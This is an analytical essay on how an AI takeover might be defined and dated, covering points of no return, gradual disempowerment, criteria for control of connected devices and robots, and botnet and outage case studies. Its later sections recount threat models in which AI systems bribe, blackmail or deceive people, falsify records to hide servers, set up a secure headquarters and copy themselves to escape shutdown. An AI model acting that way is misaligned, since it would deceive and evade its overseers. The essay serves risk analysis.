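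A system can briefly pass the critical value and still recover. If p rises above 0.385 but drops back to zero before x passes 0, x returns to −1. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) examines such cases, in which safety depends partly on how quickly the different parts of a system respond. Similarly, a society might hand too much control to machines for a year or two and still recover if its institutions were slow to change.

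*Tipping points in open systems* (2011) separates three causes of tipping:

- Bifurcation: conditions pass a critical level and the old state stops being stable, as in the equation.
- Noise: random shocks knock the system out of a state that is still stable.
- Rate: conditions change faster than the system can follow, although a slower change to the same level would have done no harm.

Tipping caused by the rate of change makes it hard to define the threshold by a level of AI. A country might adapt to machines doing half of its office work if the change took fifty years, but not if it took two. In that case, no particular share of the work would mark the tipping point.

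A tipping point can also come before or after the problem becomes visible. A cancer can become incurable months before a doctor finds it, or it can still be easy to cure when found. Similarly, if a superintelligence openly took control of devices, people would learn about their situation but not how long they had been in it.

### Kokotajlo's point of no return

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, which he defined as the day on which people who work to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He was thinking of career plans. If someone needs eight years to become influential, and the point of no return is five years away, the plan fails even if AI systems don't hold political power for another twenty. Kokotajlo gave three examples of how it might already be too late before any takeover:

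- A laboratory has a superhuman AGI in confinement, and nobody knows how to give it safe goals. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The machines may still need years to conquer the world.
- Weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques, but they earn so much money that political opposition to slowing down is too strong.
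- AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that laboratories and governments can't be brought to take the risk seriously.

The confined AGI is the most convincing of these examples because people lack a technical solution and the time to find one. In the other two cases they could still act but won't, so calling the situation irreversible requires predicting that they will not change their minds, and such predictions about politics are often wrong.

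Kokotajlo granted that influence might fade over several years instead of vanishing in a day, and that it might already have begun to fade. He evidently thinks some influence remains. He now directs the AI Futures Project, and a Lawfare podcast presents his *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy proposal for delaying superintelligence.

### Takeover before faster growth

Some forecasters date the arrival of transformative AI by economic growth, for example by the first year in which world output doubles. Kokotajlo disagreed in a second essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, arguing that a point of no return is reasonably likely to come before growth speeds up noticeably. Advances in AI would cause both events, but the two might require different AI abilities and follow those advances after different delays.

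He thought the delay before a takeover could be shorter for several reasons. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day costs as much as 3,650 workers on $100,000 a year, so it wouldn't replace many people, but a single one might be enough to direct a political faction. Faster growth also requires new products and factories, which take years to design and build, while wars and political struggles can be over sooner. Rival governments might keep their best AI systems to themselves, so that the economy hardly benefited. And an AI system with dangerous goals might at first only have to persuade officials that its developers' safety method had worked, after which further delay would help it.

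Kokotajlo also cited European colonialism, which is a good example of domination without rapid economic growth. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse this, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Colonialism is only one example, though, and he warned against relying heavily on it.

His main argument gives a good reason not to treat steady growth as a sign of safety, but that is a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. If the two events have separate causes and uncertain delays, either could come first, and he accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth speeds up. Whether takeover would come first depends on which abilities prove harder to build, and he suggested possible answers without measuring the difficulty.

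### Too late for whom?

In the discussion attached to *The date of AI Takeover*, a reviewer objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. The reviewer gave the example of using a net to stop a one-kilogram ball falling toward the ground. When it becomes too late depends on the strength of the net, not on any change in the ball's fall. Gravity adds 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb 9.8 units has to catch the ball within the first second, while a net twice as strong has two seconds.

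The reviewer also doubted that influence over AI would disappear at any identifiable point. On a pessimistic view, people lost some of it when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to focus on the problem in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that his definition already referred to a particular "we" and measured the loss against the influence that this group has now. The point of no return is when most of that remaining influence disappears, however much people had before.

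The reviewer is right about the concept, but Kokotajlo's definition still works if it names the group and the means available to it. "It is too late to stop AI" is incomplete because it doesn't specify who would stop it or how. A small charity might lose its last chance to influence AI development years before a government with the power to close data centres does. People can also postpone a point of no return by acquiring better means to intervene.

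### Hard and soft points of no return

By 2025, people debating AI risk online had distinguished two points of no return. The hard one comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft one comes when people can still turn the systems off but do not want to, because the economy, the armed forces or their romantic relationships depend on them. Supporters of the distinction think the soft point will probably come first and will be about as difficult to recover from.

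One participant thought that the soft point had clearly passed already. Another mentioned GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 in 2025, then brought back for paying customers because the public liked it. This shows that people can become attached to an AI system quickly, but OpenAI was still able to switch the model off and chose to bring it back.

The main objection to a soft point of no return is that political will can recover. If AI caused mass unemployment and governments did too little to help, voters might elect parties that promised to restrict AI. A defender replied that he meant a condition in which AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern is left, which he considered more permanent than a lack of interest.

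Japan's experience with nuclear power supports the objection. In 2010 nuclear reactors supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity, and its government planned to build more. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, public opinion turned against nuclear power, and by May 2012 every reactor was offline. Within 14 months, a rich country had stopped using a technology it depended on. But Japan could do this partly because it had other power stations and could import more gas to run them. If a country replaced its accountants, dispatchers and grid engineers with AI and stopped training new ones, after twenty years it would have no such reserve. A soft point of no return would then become harder to reverse over time, because even people who wanted to switch the systems off could not do so without causing a disaster.

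### A worked example

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how the length of a remedy affects the deadline. Suppose that AI's share of critical systems, such as power grids, payment networks and hospitals, doubles every four months. It reaches 50 per cent at month 24, and at that level people can no longer take control back. The share at month t is

50% / 2^((24 − t)/4)

Suppose also that a remedy does nothing until it is complete and then works fully. It has to be complete by month 24, which gives these deadlines:

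| Time the remedy takes | Latest start | AI's share at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Month 20 | 25% |
| 8 months | Month 16 | 12.5% |
| 12 months | Month 12 | 6.25% |
| 24 months | Month 0 | 0.8% |

This supports Kokotajlo's warning. If a government's only remedy takes 12 months, it has to start by month 12, when people still run nearly 94 per cent of critical systems. If it waits until AI runs a quarter of them, it starts eight months too late. The government might still control every system on the day it passes its point of no return, and might not realise its mistake for another year.

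The example supports the reviewer equally well. Nothing special happens to the AI systems at month 12, and in the same world another government with a four-month remedy still has eight months to decide.

A government can regain an option it has lost. Suppose that at month 18, six months after the deadline for starting the 12-month remedy, it finds a way to lengthen the doubling time from four months to eight. The share is then about 18 per cent and needs one and a half more doublings to reach 50 per cent. These now take 12 months instead of six, which is just enough time for the remedy. Month 12 was therefore a point of no return only if the government could not slow the growth.

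A real forecast would be much less precise. There is no agreed measure of AI's share of critical systems, and the decisive level might be 20 per cent in one industry and 90 in another. Growth would probably also slow once AI had taken over the systems easiest to automate.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how the gradual loss of control mentioned in the Singapore Consensus could become permanent. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and pass on ideas. Neglecting people too badly would therefore damage the institutions themselves.

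If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, this need disappears. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If machines did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their power as consumers. A strike would achieve little against an employer who didn't need the strikers. A government that raised its money from AI companies would have less reason to care what citizens wanted, and its automated police could not refuse an order.

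Humans can lose control without any AI system disobeying them. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and countries that hold back lose power to those that go ahead. Firms also stop training people for work they expect machines to take over soon, so human ability may decline before the machines arrive.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever, through investments or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment would be easy to mistake for success because output would be growing and most people might be comfortable.

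A loss of control could become effectively irreversible because it weakens people's means of reversing it. In the past, a state or an ideology that treated people badly enough eventually failed because it depended on them, but one that ran on machines might not fail. Such a loss would resemble the equation's new resting state, which remains after the push has ended. However, Kulveit and colleagues have not found the critical value. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a question for research, and they think people can still intervene.

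Another version of the idea, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" scenario, does end in a definite event. Many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in the same way. Historians could date the trigger, but they would learn little from the date about when the danger became unavoidable, because a healthier society might have survived the same shock ten years earlier.

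### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to stop a loss of control even if they noticed it, because each institution they might use to do so is under pressure from the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the state supports citizens who have lost their wages, it gains power over them just as it stops depending on them for taxes.

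States that live on oil revenue are the best existing evidence for this last step, because many of them are less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an important exception. It became very rich from oil but remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions and was used to taxing its people before it found oil. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on a country's institutions at the start of the change, and varies more than the general argument implies.

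People might also keep their influence by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a counterexample, since it began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is a fair reason not to rely on old wealth during fast growth, although the aristocracy took generations to decline and still owns a good deal of land.

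In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios more broadly, arguing that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it. They show a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas the history of technology is full of conflict, organised resistance and reversals. People also respond to what they believe about a technology, not just to its measurable effects. Jedlička therefore expects that the future may branch or change direction suddenly, and he proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is near. Such a break could come before any machine reached the technological threshold, or even if none ever did.

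Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict, and any forecast that assumes decades of passivity is doubtful. But they do discuss attempts to resist, and they claim that resistance will become less effective. Historically, most successful resistance has occurred in societies that needed the people who were resisting. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while workers and voters still have something to withhold. Expectations can also make matters worse. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Similarly, a government that expected a rival to gain control of superintelligence might rush to build its own.

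### Does a definition need a moment?

A gradual change can be real even if nobody can say on which date it began, as with the Industrial Revolution. When people need a date for such a change, they usually choose a rule. Many countries treat everyone as an adult from the age of 18, although people mature gradually. In the United States, a committee of economists decides when recessions begin, and it did not announce until December 2008 that one had started in December 2007.

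The singularity could be a period of this kind. Someone who defines it by loss of control could date it to the first year in which AI systems make more than half of major corporate decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking that proportion, along with AI's share of national income and its role in drafting laws. A rule like this would let people agree on a date, but they could not tell from the date whether the loss of control was still reversible. For that they need a deadline for acting, which depends on what they can do and how long it takes.

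If the singularity were defined by control of devices, someone would still have to decide how many devices were enough. A command to a machine happens at a definite time, but AI systems could take over power stations, lorry fleets and factories one at a time over many years, often at their owners' request.

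## What would it mean to control the world's connected devices and robots?

Controlling a device can mean anything from sending it one message to holding it permanently against its owner's will. Five conditions separate these cases, and an engineer could check each of them:

- Reach: a command sent over a network arrives at the device.
- Authority: the device carries out the command.
- Persistence: the device still carries out commands after a restart, a software update or a repair.
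- Coordination: the device's work serves the same plan as the work of other devices.
- Exclusivity: the owner cannot take the device back.

Reach and authority can be checked in seconds by sending a harmless command and seeing what happens. Testing persistence means restarting or repairing the device and then trying again. Coordination can be tested only across many devices, and how hard it is depends on the plan. Keeping a country's shops stocked takes far more coordination than switching everything off at once. Exclusivity is the hardest to check because it is tested only when an owner tries to get the device back.

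The word "controls" in the device-control criterion could therefore mean authority alone, or both authority and exclusivity if the devices must obey even when their owners object.

### Why reach and authority fall short of takeover

Several companies already have the access and authority to change the software on millions of machines. Apple has more than two billion devices in active use and can send new software to most of them. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because of a fault in its driver-assistance system, and fixed it mainly with a software update. Hardly anyone would call this a takeover, because courts can give these companies orders, customers can leave them, and anyone who distrusts an update can switch the device off.

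Counting the devices that answer a command can therefore greatly exaggerate control. Suppose a person or AI system, the commander, sends a command to 10,000 factory robots. It reaches 8,000 of them, and 6,000 carry it out. After a week of restarts and repairs, 3,000 still respond. Of those, 1,500 do work that fits the commander's plan, but their owners can recover 1,350 of them at any time. The commander started with authority over 60 per cent of the robots but meets all five conditions for only 150, or 1.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but any real count would shrink in the same way.

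A simple equation describes the contest over persistence and exclusivity. Let c be the share of devices that the commander holds. Each day the owners free a fraction r of the held devices, and the commander retakes a fraction q of the free ones:

dc/dt = q(1 − c) − rc

The share settles where gains and losses are equal, at c = q/(q + r). If the owners free 20 per cent of held devices a day (r) and the commander retakes 5 per cent of free ones (q), the commander ends up with 20 per cent of the devices whatever the starting share, even after seizing every device on the first day. If the owners also repair each device so that nobody can retake it, q is zero, and after three weeks the commander holds less than 1 per cent.

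But if the owners are slow, with a recovery rate of 1 per cent a day, the same commander keeps 83 per cent. Owners might be that slow if they needed the seized machines to make the repairs, for instance if they had lost control of the telephones, the lorries carrying spare parts and the computers holding the repair manuals. The number of machines seized on the first day therefore matters less than how many working machines and trained people the owners have left.

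### How many connected devices are there?

The Internet of Things, or IoT, is the industry's name for connected objects other than phones and computers. Ericsson (2026), a Swedish maker of network equipment, put the number of IoT connections at 22.3 billion at the end of 2025. About 17.5 billion of them use short-range technologies such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and 4.5 billion use mobile networks. IoT Analytics (2026), a market research company, put the total at 21.1 billion, with businesses and other organisations accounting for 45 per cent. The world also has about 8.8 billion mobile subscriptions, though many people have more than one. Adding these to the IoT connections gives roughly 30 billion, or nearly four per person.

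More than three-quarters of the IoT connections are short-range, so a distant controller can usually reach those devices only through something nearby, such as a router or a phone. Devices on mobile networks are easier to reach from far away, but only while an operator keeps the right network running. According to Ericsson, 80 operators had completely shut down their third-generation networks by the end of 2025, and 46 had shut down their second-generation ones. Devices that could use only those networks could no longer be reached, even by their owners.

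The totals also depend on what counts as a device. IoT Analytics' *Connected IoT device market update* (2024) counts gateways, which collect data from sensors and pass it on, but not the wired sensors and other equipment connected through them. Its total for 2023 was 16.6 billion, including 0.7 billion wired gateways, controllers and similar machines. Those machines connected another 23.4 billion wired devices that the total leaves out, an average of 33 each, and in a factory each can connect more than 100.

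A count that included everything would have totalled 40 billion devices. A commander who held only the 0.7 billion gateways and controllers would have held less than 2 per cent of that total. But other equipment connects through those gateways and controllers, so the commander could have blocked or falsified messages to and from 60 per cent of all devices. Whether the commander controlled a negligible share or a majority would therefore depend on whether people counted the devices held or the devices whose messages could be blocked or falsified.

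Most connected devices also have very little physical power. Transforma Insights, another research company, forecasts that the largest groups in 2035 will include inventory equipment (mainly electronic price labels on shop shelves), audiovisual equipment such as televisions and smart speakers, and lighting and building automation. The world has about 5 million industrial robots, equal to 0.02 per cent of today's IoT connections, so a superintelligence could control 99 per cent of connected devices without controlling any industrial robots.

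### What could a remote commander do with each kind of machine?

#### Phones, computers and household devices

Phones and computers exert almost no physical force, so controlling them would affect the physical world mainly through the people who use them. It would make it possible to listen to conversations, forge messages, move money or give false directions. People would then do the physical work without knowing whose instructions they were following. A phone's battery lasts about a day, so its owner could let it run down or put the phone in a drawer, though someone who needs it to get paid or to open the office door might be reluctant to do either.

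Household and shop devices can do only a narrow range of things. A hijacked price label can show the wrong price, and a hijacked lock can keep someone out of their home. Heaters and air conditioners matter more because they use a lot of electricity, and very many of them switching at once could strain a local grid. Owners can cut the power to most of these devices at a plug or fuse. The devices also come from thousands of manufacturers and run many kinds of software, so a command that works on one lamp may not work on another.

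#### Data centres

Data centres, which are buildings full of computers, used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. A commander who controlled them could stop payments, hospital records and airline bookings, or use the computers for its own calculations. The buildings cannot move, they need constant power and cooling, and staff can cut the power by hand. Cutting it would strongly limit the commander's control, but everyone who depends on the building would lose its services too. A superintelligence that ran in a data centre would presumably give priority to keeping that building over any number of televisions.

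#### Vehicles

The world has roughly 1.6 billion motor vehicles, only a minority of which have a built-in data connection. Remote commands might lock a connected car's doors or prevent it from starting, and some could interfere with the car while it is moving. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers remotely interfered with the transmission and brakes of a moving Jeep.

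Most cars still can't drive themselves, however, so a commander could block roads with stranded cars much more easily than it could use them to deliver anything. In most cars the brake pedal is also still physically connected to the brakes. Self-driving lorries and taxis can carry goods or people to a place the commander chooses, but they are still a tiny part of the world's fleet. Someone also has to refuel or recharge them, usually within several hundred kilometres.

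#### Industrial control systems

Industrial control systems are the computers that open valves, start pumps and switch electrical circuits. They give a commander more physical power than any other class on this list, who could use them to cut off electricity or water, or to damage the machines that supply either. Operators keep many of these systems off the public internet. In 2024 the security company Censys found about 145,000 exposed to it, very few compared with the hundreds of millions of gateways and controllers in use. But that figure excludes systems reachable indirectly through a company's office network. ProcessOnline's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* describes a market push to merge information technology with the systems that control physical equipment, so isolation will probably protect fewer sites in future.

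Manual operation is the other important limit. In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over grid operators' controls. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual switches and the companies had staff who knew how to use them. A more automated grid with fewer staff might have taken much longer to recover.

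#### Industrial robots

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a summary of the trade body's World Robotics 2026 report. The number grew by 9 per cent that year and was more than twice as high as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 354,000 of them in China. Chinese factories had around 2 million robots in total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). Worldwide installations should reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If the total number in operation keeps growing by 9 per cent a year, it will be about 7 million by the end of 2029.

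Whoever controlled the world's five million industrial robots could get a great deal of work from them, but mostly the work they already do. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59 per cent of new robots handle materials or load and unload other machines, and 16 per cent weld or solder. The controller could stop production, make faulty parts or injure someone within reach of an arm. Making a different product would be much harder. A typical robot is bolted to the floor, has a tool for one job, and needs parts to arrive in the right position. To turn a line that welds car doors into one that makes pumps, someone has to fit new tools and bring new materials.

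Owners have good ways to regain control of their robots. Factories normally fit emergency stops that cut power to the motors, and the fences that keep people out of a robot arm's reach also protect whoever cuts the power. The robots also run different software, because each manufacturer generally uses its own control system. In China, domestic manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in 2025, and foreign manufacturers supplied the other 159,000.

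There are also far more people than robots in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports a world average of 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66 employees. If their owners lost control of all those robots, the workers around them could still reach the power switches.

#### Service robots and humanoids

Service robots work outside factory production and can often move around. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional robots and 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025. These figures cover one year's sales by a sample of 238 suppliers, so the number in use is larger, and they shouldn't be added to the count of industrial robots. Nearly half of the professional robots move goods, for example around warehouses. Most of the rest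 work in hospitality or clean floors. Suppliers also sold 8,400 surgical robots, which could seriously harm a patient but can't leave the operating theatre.

Most consumer robots do household chores such as cleaning floors. A seized vacuum cleaner with a camera could be used to spy on a household, and thousands of seized warehouse carts could block the aisles and halt deliveries. Most of these robots can't climb stairs, and their batteries usually last only hours before they have to return to a charger, which the owner can unplug.

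Humanoid robots come closest to the popular picture of machines taking over, because a robot shaped like a person could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people. Only about 7,000 humanoids taller than 140 centimetres were sold in 2025, roughly one for every half a million workers in the world. Most current uses are specialised, and many require a person to operate the robot remotely.

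Remote operation is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because a remotely operated robot already carries out commands sent from elsewhere. Its own software can't yet do the job, but a superintelligence could take the human operator's place and might do the job better. The number of humanoids, their batteries and the quality of their hands would still limit what it could do with them. If factories sold 70 million a year instead of 7,000, only the batteries and hands would remain as limits, and engineers are working on both.

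### How much have past events reached?

A botnet is a network of devices that someone commands without their owners' knowledge. Botnets and faulty updates are the best available evidence about large-scale control of devices.

#### Botnets

The Mirai botnet of 2016 consisted mainly of cameras, routers and video recorders. At its peak it held about 600,000 devices, or about 0.01 per cent of the world's roughly 6.4 billion connected things. On 21 October 2016 an attack using part of the botnet flooded Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and many Americans had trouble reaching Twitter, Netflix and Reddit for much of the day.

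Mirai's control of each device was easily lost. It ran only in temporary memory, so restarting a camera removed it, though Mirai could soon infect the camera again unless the owner secured it. After Mirai's author published the program, rivals built their own versions and competed for the same devices, so control became less coordinated as the copies multiplied.

Later botnets were larger. In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had dismantled 911 S5, which the director of the FBI called probably the largest botnet ever. It had used home Windows computers at more than 19 million internet addresses. A home computer's internet address can change, so the number of computers was probably smaller, but even 19 million would be only about 1.4 per cent of the world's 1.4 billion Windows machines. Criminals rented the computers' internet connections to disguise where they were. The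 botnet operated for years, partly because this used so little of each computer's capacity that its owner could keep working without noticing.

A botnet can persist because its malware is hard to remove from individual devices or because its operators can replace what they lose. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than 10 million devices, many of them cheap television boxes. Many of these boxes came with the malware already installed, so a factory reset did not remove it. In March 2026 American authorities and their partners disrupted four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf, that had together infected more than 3 million devices. Kimwolf's operators had already rebuilt their command network after earlier disruptions.

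#### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty update, rather than an attack, caused the outage of July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent the update to computers running its software, and it made Windows crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, by which time it had disabled an average of about 109,000 computers a minute.

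Microsoft said the outage had wide economic and social effects because many businesses that use CrowdStrike run critical services. TechTarget reported that it halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, with effects that continued into the following week. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights on the first day. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion, well above the $1.4 billion minimum for what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control. A botnet of 10 million television boxes has never caused anything similar, so who owns the machines and what they are used for matter more than how many there are.

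Repairing the computers took much longer than disabling them. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* noted that there was no automatic fix and that some machines had to be started in safe mode. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft released a repair tool that administrators could run from a USB drive, but someone still had to take the drive to each computer. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million would take about 2.1 million hours. A hundred thousand technicians could finish in 21 hours each, while a thousand would need about a year of full-time work. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024) reported within days that a significant number were working again, and CrowdStrike later said that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were back online within a week.

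The outage also shows how disabling a machine differs from controlling it. The faulty update kept computers crashing even after restarts, and CrowdStrike couldn't send commands to a crashed computer. Anyone who wanted to use the world's computers would have to keep them working, which would also help the people trying to regain control of them.

The table scores each event on the five conditions, counting only the devices it affected. The shares for BadBox 2.0 and the four botnets of 2026 are calculated from Ericsson's total of 22.3 billion IoT connections.

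| Event | Share of stock | Reach | Authority | Persistence | Coordination | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | 0.01% of connected things | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, until rivals divided it | No |
| 911 S5, to 2024 | At most 1.4% of Windows machines | Yes | Partly, mainly to relay traffic | Yes | No, many renters with separate aims | No |
| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | 0.04% of IoT connections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
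| Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others, to 2026 | 0.01% of IoT connections | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 0.6% of Windows machines | Yes, until the crash | Yes, for one update | No | No | No |

None of these events came close to exclusive control. Owners could always unplug a device, erase it or throw it away, and the police could seize the computers that sent the commands. The botnet operators were people, who made mistakes and could go to prison. A superintelligence might make fewer mistakes, so these cases cannot show how long it could keep control. They are better evidence of how owners can recover. Owners who had spare machines, physical access and enough technicians recovered fairly quickly, and a superintelligence would have to remove those advantages or work around them.

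### What fraction should count?

A usable criterion has to require control of some fraction of the world's connected devices, short of all of them. Control of every device would never be achieved, because some are always broken, out of range or without power. If control of any devices at all were enough, people with botnets would have met the criterion years ago, and a superintelligence would meet it by controlling a single device. The right fraction depends on whether control means being able to stop devices or being able to run them.

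Suppose supplying a product takes five machines in a row: a power station, a factory line, a warehouse system, a lorry and a shop's till. Suppose also that the commander controls the same share of machines at every stage, scattered at random, and that nobody can replace one machine with another. The commander can interrupt a supply chain by controlling any one of its five machines, but needs all five to run it alone.

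| Share held at each stage | Chains the commander can interrupt | Chains it can run alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Practically none |
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 95% | Nearly all | 77% |

Real supply chains have spare lorries and alternative suppliers, so they are harder to interrupt than the table implies. The difference between the columns is still large enough to matter. A commander with a fifth of the machines could do enormous damage without being able to supply one town.

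The figures in the last column can be higher if the commander chooses machines that already work together instead of taking them at random. Half of the machines at each stage can then give it half of all the chains instead of 3 per cent. A botnet resembles the random case because it collects whatever devices are vulnerable. An AI system that companies had put in charge of their whole operation, from the factory to the lorry, would start with complete chains. Machines whose owners willingly hand over control could therefore be more useful than a much larger number of seized devices.

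The ability to run devices is a better test of the singularity than the ability to disable them. Disabling them is too easy, as the CrowdStrike outage showed when it caused widespread disruption by crashing less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, without any machine intelligence. The criterion should also measure working capacity, because a count of devices gives an electronic price label the same weight as a power station's controller.

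| Class | What to measure | Why a count of devices misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water | Share of supply | One control room can run many sites |
| Telecommunications | Share of traffic | A few large links carry much of it |
| Data centres | Share of electrical power used | Sites differ greatly in size |
| Freight | Share of goods moved, by weight and distance | The largest container ships carry as much as about 10,000 lorries |
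| Factories, including their robots | Share of output | Robots differ in what they make, and many factories have none |

Phones, televisions, household appliances and vacuum cleaners can be left out because controlling them adds little physical capacity, though phones would matter greatly for persuading people. Humanoid robots are too few to include now but would need their own row if they numbered in the millions. Weapons belong on the list, but armed forces do not publish the necessary figures.

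With these classes, the criterion could require a superintelligence to command more than half of the capacity in each, across countries that produce more than half of the world's output, and to keep it for 90 days while the owners try to take it back. Because the threshold applies to each class, controlling a very large share of data centres would not make up for having no lorries. The country requirement prevents a local takeover from counting as a global one, which could otherwise happen because about 70 per cent of the IoT devices on mobile networks are in North East Asia. Ninety days is much longer than most companies needed to recover from the CrowdStrike outage.

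Other thresholds, such as two-thirds of capacity or a full year, would be just as defensible, as with any rule for dating a gradual change. Even the thresholds chosen here would be very hard to meet. Keeping control of half the world's freight for three months against determined owners would require far more than access to the computers, because lorries also need fuel, repairs, and drivers or self-driving systems.

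If AI systems run most power stations and ports at their owners' request, nobody is trying to take back control, so the criterion of the 90-day contest is not met and exclusivity remains unknown. Owners could learn part of the answer in advance through drills, such as running a port without its AI system for a day each year and recording how much cargo still moved. A port that moved 80 per cent of its usual cargo would have a real alternative, while one that moved 5 per cent would depend on the system almost completely, even though the system had never refused a command.

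## Would control of devices and robots be enough to hold power?

Someone can control a machine without being able to keep it running. A superintelligence that passed the 90-day test would control most of the world's power stations, ports and factories, but it might still depend on people to mine the fuel, make the spare parts and do the repairs. To hold power, it would have to get its orders carried out for years, even when people refused to cooperate.

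Human rulers have failed to hold power through physical control alone. In March 1920 mutinous troops occupied Berlin and the politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. About 12 million workers went on strike, which cut off most of the capital's transport, water and electricity, and civil servants refused to carry out his orders. Kapp gave up after four days, although his soldiers still held the government buildings. But in occupied France during the Second World War, most railway workers and power engineers kept working, partly because their neighbours needed trains and electricity too. A ruler who depends on people can therefore last if those people keep working.

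### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems could win a war against humanity without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed for the sake of argument that the systems wanted to overthrow humanity, worked together, and could each do whatever a skilled person could do remotely from a computer. He asked only whether they would succeed.

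His argument relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running one:

1. Training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 calculations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 calculations a second.
3. The amount of computing used for training could therefore run a copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.
4. It could equally run 300 million copies for a year each, which is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

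The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so their number might soon reach billions. The inputs are rough guesses, but the argument doesn't depend on their being accurate. If a copy cost ten times as much to run, there would still be 30 million, far more than the number of soldiers in any country.

People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky thought that the AI systems would avoid this by acquiring an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run computers and factories safely. They might bribe or blackmail people into renting property for them, so that the headquarters officially belonged to humans. Or they might falsify a company's records so that its servers seemed to be doing the company's work. From there they could build military equipment and break into other computers, until they could control or disable most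 of the equipment people would use against them.

He expected some warning signs, but noted that revolutions have them too, and people can still go from quiet to fighting very quickly. Rival companies and governments with their own AI systems would be little protection if those systems took the other side. He also did not think that keeping the number of AI systems small would be safe, because a single escaped copy could rent computers through human allies and multiply, with few other AI systems to compete with it.

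Karnofsky compared the AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation through the Internet. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that AI is harmless because it has no body. But the people on the other planet would have their own power stations, while AI systems would depend on ours, so an attack that brought down the electricity grid would also stop the AI systems.

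### Building before attacking

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a superintelligence to escape this dependence by inventing new technology. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can be sure what a superintelligence would want. It would not need a robot army at first, because it could get people to do its first physical jobs by paying or deceiving them. Living cells show that tiny factories can copy themselves from common materials, and a superintelligence might learn to design something similar.

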